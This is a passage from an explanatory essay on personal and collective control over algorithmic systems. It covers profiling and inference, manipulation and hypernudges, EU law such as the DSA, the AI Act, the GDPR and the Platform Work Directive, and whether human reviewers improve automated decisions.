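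User ratings are a weak safeguard too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI had more influence on decisions when it tailored its advice to the user's context, but found no detectable change in how favourably users rated it. Users did report feeling more influenced, so asking about influence may be more useful than asking about satisfaction. The objection is strongest where the only evidence that the advice was good is that Ana now agrees with it, and weakest where there is an outside standard, such as the fees on her pension.

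### Assistants that ask questions

Some designers want the assistant to question people's preferences instead of steering them. A conversational recommender system starts with a few suggestions, asks what the user thinks of them, and revises its suggestions as the conversation continues. Lara and del Valle think this is not enough, because a person can answer without thinking about which desires she wants to have. They propose a "Socratic" version, based on an earlier design for an assistant that helps people reason about moral questions without giving them answers.

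In their example, a user asks an assistant for a film. The assistant first lists the preferences that his past choices seem to show, such as philosophical depth over easy entertainment. He replies that he also likes action and visual effects. The assistant adds this to the list, points out that it conflicts with the first preference, and asks him to rank them before it recommends anything. It may test whether his preferences are consistent, whether he knows the relevant facts, and whether he has considered alternatives, but it may not tell him which preferences to have. With Ana, it might point out that she wants both to clear her debt quickly and to keep visiting her mother, and ask which matters more.

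This is less paternalistic than a default, though it still influences the user. The assistant chooses which conflicts to raise, and a flattering description of someone's taste may change that taste. Lara and del Valle also worry that people will not put up with the questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives some reason to think they might, because it found that people asking for advice preferred an AI adviser that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision. The companies may be harder to persuade, since a streaming service that depends on viewing time has little to gain from an assistant that leads users to realise they would rather stop watching.

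## The case for personal control over data and ranking

A company that builds an assistant for Ana also decides what the assistant records about her and what it shows her. The fifth view is that the person affected should make both decisions, because whoever makes them can direct that person's behavior without giving orders. Software that has learned when Ana buys on impulse, and that also chooses what she sees, can get her to spend more even though she makes every purchase herself.

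Personal control would be incomplete if it covered only data or only ranking. If Ana could delete her data but not change the ranking, the company could still put first whatever earned it the most. If she could change only the ranking, the company could keep inferring facts about her and use them elsewhere, for instance to set the prices it offers her.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, say that respect for autonomy may require giving people control over their data, along with meaningful consent, real alternatives and adequate information. They add that software cannot literally respect anyone, so the duties fall on the people who design and use it. On relational accounts of autonomy, the company's power over Ana is a problem even if the company behaves well.

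### From behaviour to ranking and back

Suppose Lena uses an app that shows short videos. The software repeats four steps:

1. It records her behaviour. At eleven at night she watches a video about insomnia to the end and skips two about football.
2. It infers traits from the record, such as a high chance that she sleeps badly and a low interest in football.
3. It ranks the available items by how likely she is to watch them, and puts another video about sleep at the top, followed by an advertisement for a pillow.
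4. It records how she responds, and the cycle starts again.

Lena may have watched the first video because her sister can't sleep. After a week her record contains twenty videos about insomnia, most of which she saw because the app put them at the top. The record now looks like strong evidence of a sleep problem. It also contains little that could correct the guess about football, since the app has almost stopped showing her football.

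Software can also infer facts that a person has deliberately kept to herself. Suppose 1,000 customers of an online pharmacy fill in a health questionnaire, and 100 of them report that they have diabetes. Of those 100, 60 have bought both sugar-free sweets and a certain foot cream. Of the other 900, only 18 have bought both. Lena skipped the questionnaire, but she has bought both products. If she resembles the customers who answered, the chance that she has diabetes is

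60 / (60 + 18) ≈ 77%

Without her purchases, the pharmacy's best estimate would have been 10%. The guess based on her purchases will be wrong for nearly a quarter of customers like her, who may then see advertisements for a disease they do not have.

Lena could not have prevented this by saying nothing about her health, because the pharmacy learned the pattern from other people. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of data, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something determine what a company can infer about everyone else. If Lena has her purchases deleted, the pharmacy loses its guess about her but can use the same pattern to make it again the next time she buys both products. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact deserve the same protection as data that state it. The ruling strengthens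 Lena's rights over the guess but gives her no rights over the pattern.

### Hypernudges and manipulation

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to each person. The cafeteria director in Sunstein and Thaler's example puts the same food first for every customer. A hypernudge changes with what the person has just done and with trends among other users. It also sends data back to the company, which can reuse them for other purposes. Yeung considers hypernudges especially powerful because they are adaptable and hard to notice. She doubts that asking for consent is enough to make hypernudges legitimate.

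A hypernudge can be harmless, so the fifth view needs a separate account of what makes an influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons that a person can weigh. Coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives, but she knows that someone is forcing her, whereas a manipulated person believes that she is making up her own mind.

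A music service that builds Lena a new playlist every week from her listening is using a hypernudge. The service is not manipulating her if she knows that software picks the songs and it picks them because she is likely to enjoy them. The case is less clear if the service secretly favours songs on which it pays lower royalties. But this exploits little more than her habit of letting the next song play, so it resembles undisclosed advertising more than manipulation. The stakes are also low. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow a comparison from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who considers restricting someone's religion a serious matter but thinks having to stop at a red light hardly affects her autonomy.

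Autoplay, which starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it, is harder to classify. It exploits a weakness, people's tendency to stick with the default, but it does so openly, often with a countdown on the screen. Autoplay is not manipulation if the influence itself has to be hidden, but it may be if it is enough that viewers do not realise how strongly inertia affects them. A version that learned that Lena rarely stops after midnight, and shortened her countdown at that hour, would be much closer to manipulation, because she would have no way of noticing the change. The ordinary version also shows a limit of the definition, since a company can take advantage of people without hiding what it is doing.

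In the third case, a shopping app infers from the hour and from Lena's slow, error-filled typing that she is tired, then offers her a sofa on credit. The offer may be truthful, and she can refuse it with one tap. It still meets every part of the definition, because the app hides the reason for its timing, tiredness impairs her judgment, and the app targeted her for being tired. One test is whether the offer would still work if the app added "We are showing you this now because you seem tired". An honest recommendation would, but this one probably would not. The app could also use the same inference to help Lena, by holding her order until the morning.

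Companies have at least considered inferences of this kind. In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. Experiments can test how much such influence changes what people do.

### A feed without profiling

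The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives users some control over ranking. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language the main criteria it uses to recommend items and why some criteria count for more than others. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from where they see the ranked items. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first.

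These articles cover the third step of the cycle but not the first two. Even if Lena chooses to see the newest posts first, the platform may still record what she watches, subject to the GDPR. The law also lets the platform make the profiled feed the default.

In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a Dutch court over how easy it must be to choose a feed without profiling. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* describes how Meta hid that feed behind a logo and returned users to its profiled feed each time they opened the app. People who chose the feed without profiling also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

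On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court saw choosing a feed as a deliberate act, which a user does not decide to undo by moving to another part of the app. The court also held that making people choose again every time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to reach. Meta argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch elections at the end of that month, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months.

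A higher court gave Meta until the end of December, and the company reported that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, except for about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, though it still disagrees and plans to contest it in full proceedings. The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days and could then ignore the order without paying more, unless a court set a new penalty.

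Bits of Freedom did not win on every point. The judges thought a small "v" next to "For You" was a clear enough sign of a menu. They did not rule on the missing features because the group had not based a claim on them, so a Dutch user who refuses profiling may still get an app with fewer features.

In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom reports that after months of testing, Meta appeared to comply with all the orders. The group had strong reason to look for failures, so this is fairly good evidence. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling covers only the Netherlands, and Fabbri points out that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version other Europeans have.

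### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, and has applied since February 2025. A system falls under its main ban on manipulation if it meets all of these conditions:

- it uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive
- it has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision
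- it leads someone to a decision that they would not otherwise have made
- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A related ban covers AI that exploits people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Lena's playlist is clearly legal under these rules. Autoplay probably is too, and a simple version does not use AI at all. Even the sofa offer may be legal, because tiredness is not a listed weakness and one unwise purchase would rarely count as significant harm, although a loan Lena could not repay might. The ban therefore covers much less than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which does not require harm. A narrow ban makes sense when the fines are so high, but it leaves most everyday manipulation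 to consumer law.

The European Commission proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that users could turn off endless scrolling and autoplay. The proposal would also ban "dark patterns", designs such as fake countdowns that steer people into decisions they might not freely make.

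The sofa offer would come under a different part of the proposal. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes new safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, especially those due to age or other characteristics. Much will depend on whether a vulnerability that lasts only one evening counts. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but think parts of the text need clarifying. They leave open whether it protects people well enough from personalised prices and in dealings with AI agents. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, so it is not yet law.

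The Commission is also using existing law. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

### Personal data for AI

These laws and proposals would give people more control over what they see, but the member states want to make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI. Their position of 21 October 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, the package that might have rewritten Article 22, would add an Article 88 bis to the GDPR.

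Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which does not require the person's agreement. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, which analyses the draft of 2 October, explains that a company relying on legitimate interest must show that its interest is real, lawful and clearly defined, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it. Article 88 bis would confirm that companies may rely on this ground to develop and operate AI.

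Writing into law that legitimate interest can justify using personal data for AI may change little, since European data protection authorities accepted in 2024 that it can in some cases. But European Law Blog objects that lawmakers would be settling part of the legal test in advance for a whole technology, which could influence how regulators judge the test's other parts. "Operating" AI also covers what people type into a chatbot, including what they reveal about others.

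noyb's *AI*, a response by the Austrian privacy group, goes much further. It describes the change as "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use almost any personal data for AI, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers. That probably overstates the legal effect, because a company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. But noyb is right that nobody would have to ask Lena first. She would have to find out about the use and object to it afterwards.

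Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's text keeps Lena's right to object. Under the GDPR, however, a company can reject an objection if it has compelling grounds. Even a successful objection would remove only her own data, and the pharmacy example shows how much a system can learn about her from other people's data.

According to The Brussels Times, the Council has added safeguards to a separate exception that would allow the use of sensitive data in AI. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

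### Controls that few people use

The most serious objection to the fifth view is that most people will never use the tools it gives them. Lena may have accounts with a hundred companies. Spending ten minutes a year on the settings of each would take her almost 17 hours, and she would still not know what the companies infer about her. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by wondering whether users will use the control they have won. The European Commission did not know either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

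Consent has a similar weakness, because a click may depend more on the design of a page than on what the person wants. In a 2020 experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues varied the pop-ups that ask for permission to track people online. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although nothing about the tracking had changed. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Companies can point to such clicks as proof that people agreed.

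Low use of a control does not show that people are happy without it. Before the Dutch ruling, for example, someone who wanted the newest posts first had to choose them again at every visit. Meta could now publish the share of users who choose a feed without profiling in the Netherlands, where the app remembers the choice, and in Belgium, where the ruling does not apply. A much larger share in the Netherlands would suggest that the design had been holding people back. If few Dutch users chose that feed either, the objection would be much stronger.

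Defenders of personal control can reply that a default can protect people who never open the settings. If feeds used profiling only when users asked for it, Lena would be protected from her first day, and the company would have to persuade her to give up that protection. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats in the European Parliament would make recommendations without personalisation the default and allow addictive features only with explicit consent. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the group, objects that the Commission's "off" switch places all the responsibility on the user.

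A default works only if companies cannot wear people down with repeated requests to change it. The Commission had proposed letting people set their tracking preference once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. Rudl reports that the Council rejected this. Under the Council's version, once a user had accepted or refused cookies, the small files that many sites use for tracking, a website would have to wait four months before asking again. But each site could ask separately, so someone who visits fifty sites might face 150 requests a year.

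A strict default also has a drawback, because many people may like a personalised feed and would have to turn it on. That seems a small inconvenience if one tap is enough, and people who prefer profiling can find the setting more easily than people who do not know that profiling is happening.

Having options, and even using them, may not give people control. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person who opts faces a life-changing decision and makes it her own, while a person who drifts enters a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can weaken people's ability to opt while they still appear to be opting. For example, a student might choose computer science because AI has made it look like the obvious career, even as AI changes the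 entry-level jobs that the degree used to lead to. The student compared several courses and nobody deceived him, but he may never have questioned the picture of the future he based his choice on.

Ji supports this with philosophical argument and individual cases, not measurements, and is concerned with decisions that shape a life, unlike the choice in a cookie pop-up. The argument matters for feeds because they can influence such decisions over time. Suppose a seventeen-year-old spends two years watching videos of people who left school and became rich by trading, and then leaves school himself. He could have switched feeds in the settings at any time, but he had little reason to, because he could not see what his feed was leaving out.

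A default without profiling might have shown him a wider range of lives, though the newest posts from the same traders would have helped him little. Any protection would have come without a decision by him, so in Ullmann-Margalit's terms he would still have been drifting, though in a safer direction. Someone else also chooses the default, and a single user can influence that choice only as a voter or as a member of a group such as Bits of Freedom. The more the fifth view relies on defaults to protect people, the weaker its claim that each person is in control.

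## The case for collective control

A default protects Lena only if whoever sets it has her interests in mind, and she has little say in who that is. Nadia, who reviews fraud flags at the ride-hailing company, can clear a driver who took a detour around a closed bridge, but she can't change the rule that will flag the next driver too. On the sixth view, neither a user nor a reviewer can correct a system whose rules others make, so the people subject to those rules should share the power to make them. Workers would have a say in the software that manages them, and citizens would have a say in the software that ranks their news or decides their benefits.

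People could exercise collective control through a union, an elected council or a parliament, without voting on every line of code. A company might have to tell them about a new rule, hear their objections before adopting it, or get their agreement. Information and a hearing both help, but only a duty to get agreement stops the company from adopting the rule over their objections.

### Freedom and the doorkeeper

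The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her life at will. He compares a dominated person to someone whose doors are open but whose doorkeeper could easily shut them. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this account to AI and describes the remedy as "antipower", which gives the weaker party some power over the stronger one.

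Suppose Samir delivers food for an app that offers him short, well-paid trips and lets him finish near home. The owners could change how it assigns orders as soon as tonight, without asking him or giving a reason. Samir knows this, so he accepts orders he would rather refuse and never complains about the pay, in case refusing or complaining counts against him. Software has no will of its own, so the owners are the ones who dominate him through it. This would still be true if the owners were kinder or the algorithm more accurate. They would have less power over him if they had to negotiate changes with the couriers and defend them before an independent body.

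People who define freedom as the absence of interference will say Samir is free, because nobody has interfered with him. They can count the risk of future interference as a loss of freedom, but if the owners are reliably kind, that risk is small. Pettit's account better explains why Samir is so careful around people who have never harmed him.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objects in *Lecture I* (2024) that we can't eliminate the possibility of domination and shouldn't want to. One familiar reason is that any body strong enough to restrain Samir's employer could also interfere with Samir. Lazar adds that the ideal of non-domination merges liberty, equal standing and collective self-determination, which explain more when kept separate. But he also thinks that algorithms inevitably give their designers power over the people whose relations they mediate, so we must ask whether anyone can hold that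 power appropriately, and how. The sixth view therefore doesn't depend on Pettit's account, because someone who values collective self-determination for its own sake already has a reason to want couriers to share in making the rules.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes a related danger in government. An algocracy, as he uses the word, is a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. Machines need not seize power for this to happen, and officials may still sign every decision. His argument is short:

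1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so he can't dismiss software that decides well. He worries that good results will tempt governments to adopt systems that citizens cannot follow. He distinguishes this from the more familiar worry about privacy. A tax office could collect data with everyone's knowledge and still use it in a way that nobody understands.

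Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The method wastes less and fills orders faster, but very different products end up side by side, and workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists but could not run or correct it themselves. A taxpayer could be in a similar position if she knew that software looks for likely tax evaders but not why it picked her. Danaher argues that knowing this much is not enough, because a state that uses force against people must let them scrutinise the factors that count against them.

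The second premise describes a tendency that governments can resist. Danaher gives three causes: secrecy laws, programs that learn their own rules from data, and the way programs build on one another. Secrecy is a political choice, and an agency can often pick a simpler program. Danaher doubts this will be easy, since companies and governments both gain from secrecy. He also warns against simply dismantling such systems, which can help understaffed tax offices catch evaders.

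*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the way human rulers do. The first point is persuasive, since an opaque program that times traffic lights well violates nobody's rights. The second matters less in practice, because the agency using the software still has duties. If a tax office owes people reasons for its decisions, it still owes them when it uses a program that nobody can explain.

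### Who sets the goal of a feed

Private platforms can hold similar power over public debate. Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* that the recommender systems of very large platforms perform a public function, because they affect which news people see, which jobs they hear about and whose opinions reach an audience. Platforms should therefore not be free to choose the goals of these systems by themselves, even though they own the systems.

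Suppose a platform scores each item by

score = expected minutes of viewing + *w* × *L*

where *L* is 1 for local news and 0 for everything else. A comedy clip that Lena would probably watch for six minutes scores 6, and a two-minute report on her town council scores 2 + *w*. If *w* is zero, the clip comes first. If *w* is five, the report scores 7 and comes first. The platform sets *w*, and may set it at zero because local news earns little.

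A personal setting would let Lena raise *w* for herself, but most voters in her town would still not have seen the report, and their votes affect her. This is the best reason for people to decide the goal of a large feed collectively.

Naudts and colleagues propose a "right to constructive optimization", under which citizens and groups that represent them would help shape these goals. Its two aims, which they take from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, are self-determination and self-development, which includes learning skills and expressing oneself where others can listen. They want participation to be inclusive, politically equal, reasonable and public. They leave open how anyone would enforce the right, which is a serious gap when a platform's income depends on *w*.

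### Six ways to control workers

Work is the clearest case for the sixth view, because employers already use software to control what people do and workers have organisations that can bargain. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research on it and identified six mechanisms, of which employers use two to direct workers, two to evaluate them and two to discipline them.

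Employers can direct workers by restricting what they see or do. The freelance platform Upwork sent automatic warnings to people who typed words such as "Skype" or "phone" in a chat with a client, to stop them from taking the work elsewhere. Employers can also recommend a choice. Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Its software moved such messages up the queue, and volunteers' response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

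Evaluation starts with recording. UPS tracked its delivery drivers in enough detail to calculate that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million. Rating turns records and opinions into a score. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" rating that combined the views of managers, colleagues and clients with data on budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

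Employers discipline workers by replacing or rewarding them. Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who regularly bid for projects without winning any. Employers can reward the behaviour they want within seconds, sometimes through a game. But some workers said that bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe work, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement on platform work.

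Foremen also watched, rated and dismissed people, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that the newer software covers more of what workers do, responds at once, and is harder to understand. The mechanisms also reinforce one another. If Samir refuses an order, the app can record it, lower his rating, and then offer him fewer shifts, so he may never learn which refusal lost him his Friday evening shifts.

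Workers who resist alone have little protection. At one telecommunications company, software chose which customers salespeople should approach but gave no reasons. The salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the choices, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of them.

### The OECD survey

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The European figures below are averages for the four countries.

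| Share of managers whose firms use | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools to instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools to monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |

The first row is a weak measure of how tightly firms control people, because a program that draws up a weekly schedule counts as a tool, whether or not it uses AI. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. The differences between countries are more informative. More than three quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade union response to the survey, points out that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe and 8%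 in Japan.

About 60% of managers thought their own decisions had improved with the tools, but nearly two thirds had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

According to managers, almost two thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. The survey did not include workers, who might describe the consultation differently. But there is some evidence that workers can influence these decisions. In Japan and the four European countries, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers gave for their firms not using such tools.

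### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to regulate companies that organise paid work through apps or websites. The directive bans their software from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while she is not working or offering to work, or predicting whether she will exercise rights such as joining a union. These bans also protect the self-employed.

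A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That would protect someone like Nadia, who might otherwise hesitate to clear too many flags.

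The rules on consultation come closest to the sixth view. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces such software or substantially changes its use. It must also tell them the main parameters the software uses to make decisions and the weight of each. At least every two years, it must involve them in evaluating the software's effects on workers. The representatives may choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The platform must consult Samir's union, but it may adopt the rule even if the union objects.

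These consultation rights cover only employees. Representatives of self-employed couriers receive information about the software and can request reviews, but the platform need not consult them before it changes a rule. The directive therefore also makes employment easier to prove. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts must consider the use of monitoring and decision-making software, so the more tightly a platform manages Samir by algorithm, the stronger his claim to be an employee.

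Member states had to write all this into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in 444's Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

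A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most platform workers in the EU cannot yet rely on the new rights against their platforms. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, and in 2025 the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, raises a further concern that the Czech government could use the directive as cover for weakening labour law in other sectors.

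California's SB 947, which covers firing and discipline, does much less to give workers a say. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped a requirement to notify employees of AI systems that would affect their work, along with protections for gig workers.

### A bargain over an algorithm

Unions can negotiate for more than the law requires. In December 2021 the food delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement for its couriers in Spain with the country's two largest unions, the Workers' Commissions and the UGT. Just Eat agreed to tell workers' representatives what information its software uses to organise deliveries, such as couriers' contracts, hours and preferred times. It also agreed not to use data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex or nationality, and to set up a joint committee with the unions on the algorithm.

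Under these terms, a courier who suspects that the software penalizes people for refusing late shifts no longer has to prove it alone from her own phone. Her union can ask which factors the software uses and compare the answer with the experience of many couriers. The terms limit Just Eat's power but don't give the unions a veto over how the software assigns orders. A union that wants more has to win it at the next negotiation, and couriers who can strike together have a better chance of doing so than Samir has alone.

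Such agreements are still rare. Euronews (2025) reports that UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, counts 23 in Europe that mention algorithmic management, and that unions lack the money to hire experts on algorithms. A committee that cannot check what a company tells it may approve rules it does not understand, which the company could then present as the workers' own choice. The directive's paid expert would help, but not at a platform with only 200 workers.

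### Governments, majorities and delay

One objection is that public control may replace a powerful company with a powerful state. Public bodies also use algorithms to watch and sort people, as they did in Robodebt and in Poland's job centres. A government that could set *w* for every large feed might use it to promote its own announcements.

Defenders can reply that collective control does not have to mean control by the state. Pettit's argument applies to a welfare office as much as to an app, so the people an agency sorts need some power over it, through courts, independent regulators and organisations of their own. Green's proposal that agencies seek democratic approval before using an algorithm would also help. The reply is sound in principle, but this power is harder to secure than in the workplace, because couriers can stop delivering food, while people on benefits have nothing comparable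 to withhold.

Majorities can also use shared power against minorities. Suppose 100 couriers, 70 full-time and 30 part-time, share 50 well-paid Friday shifts each week in rotation, so everyone gets one every two weeks. The full-timers propose that the software give priority to whoever works the most hours, and they win the vote 70 to 30. Each full-timer now gets about five Friday shifts every seven weeks, and the part-timers get none. If most of the part-timers are mothers, the rule also disadvantages women.

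Danaher discusses a similar worry from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that privileged majorities may dislike automated profiling because they expect human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but Zarsky's suggestion is a good reason not to assume that a popular system is fair.

A vote therefore needs limits, and the directive sets some. No majority of couriers can authorise a platform to infer their colleagues' health or religion. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it, which can include changing or abandoning the software. Young's condition of inclusivity would also require the full-timers to hear the part-timers before the vote. These limits don't guarantee the part-timers a Friday shift, but the owners could have imposed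 the same rule without a vote, leaving the part-timers with even fewer people they could try to persuade.

The objection with the most evidence is that negotiation is too slow for platforms that can change their software in an evening. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing by employment lawyers, the Commission proposed the directive in late 2021, and lawmakers agreed on it only at the third attempt, in March 2024. More than two and a half years later, most member states had still not written it into national law.

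Negotiators can save time by agreeing on limits in advance instead of approving every update. Samir's union might let the company adjust the software freely as long as refused orders count for no more than 5% of a courier's score. For changes beyond that limit, the old rule could stay in force until the two sides agreed or an arbitrator decided, so that delay would no longer favour the company. Urgent security repairs could go ahead immediately.

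The directive sets no such limit and requires consultation only on substantial changes. A company could raise the weight of refused orders from 5% to 25% in ten steps of two percentage points, and call each step minor. A union can prevent this by insisting that both sides measure every change from the last version they agreed on, but it needs access to the software's actual settings to know when the total change has become substantial.

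## Whether human review improves decisions

Defenders of human supervision expect a reviewer like Nadia to improve fraud decisions, while people who favor whichever decider is more accurate would remove her if she made them worse. Both need evidence about whether reviewers actually catch an algorithm's errors, and whether the reviewer and algorithm together do better than either would alone. A reviewer can catch most of the errors and still make decisions worse overall if she also overturns enough correct ones.

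### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose 15 of Nadia's 300 daily flags are wrong and the other 285 drivers committed fraud. She clears 60% of the wrongly flagged drivers, which removes nine errors. She also clears 10% of the fraudsters, which adds about 28. Her review therefore raises the number of errors from 15 to about 34.

More generally, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right flags that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

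*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or equivalently *f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Nadia can overturn about 3% of the right flags, or nine of 285, before she does more harm than good. Even if she caught every wrong flag, that limit would be only about 5%.

The limit depends on how accurate the software is. If 20% of the flags were wrong, Nadia could overturn up to 15% of the correct ones and still help. If only 1% were wrong, she would have to stay below 0.6%, which is fewer than two flags a day. So when a company improves its software, a reviewer who used to reduce errors may start adding to them, even though she works the same way as before.

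In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only nine of about 37 are right, or about one in four. A company could estimate this share by investigating a random sample of overrides in depth.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A wrongful suspension can cost an honest driver a week's income, while a wrongful clearance may cost the company a few inflated fares. If a wrongful suspension is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful clearance, Nadia's review is worth having even though it more than doubles the number of errors.

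### Whether people notice wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites as evidence of automation bias, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Even the most experienced radiologists rated only about 46% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. Among the least experienced, the figures were about 20% and 80%. The experiment does not show whether such suggestions do harm overall, which depends on how often they are wrong.

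The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers would stop an algorithm from discriminating. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still influenced what they chose. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

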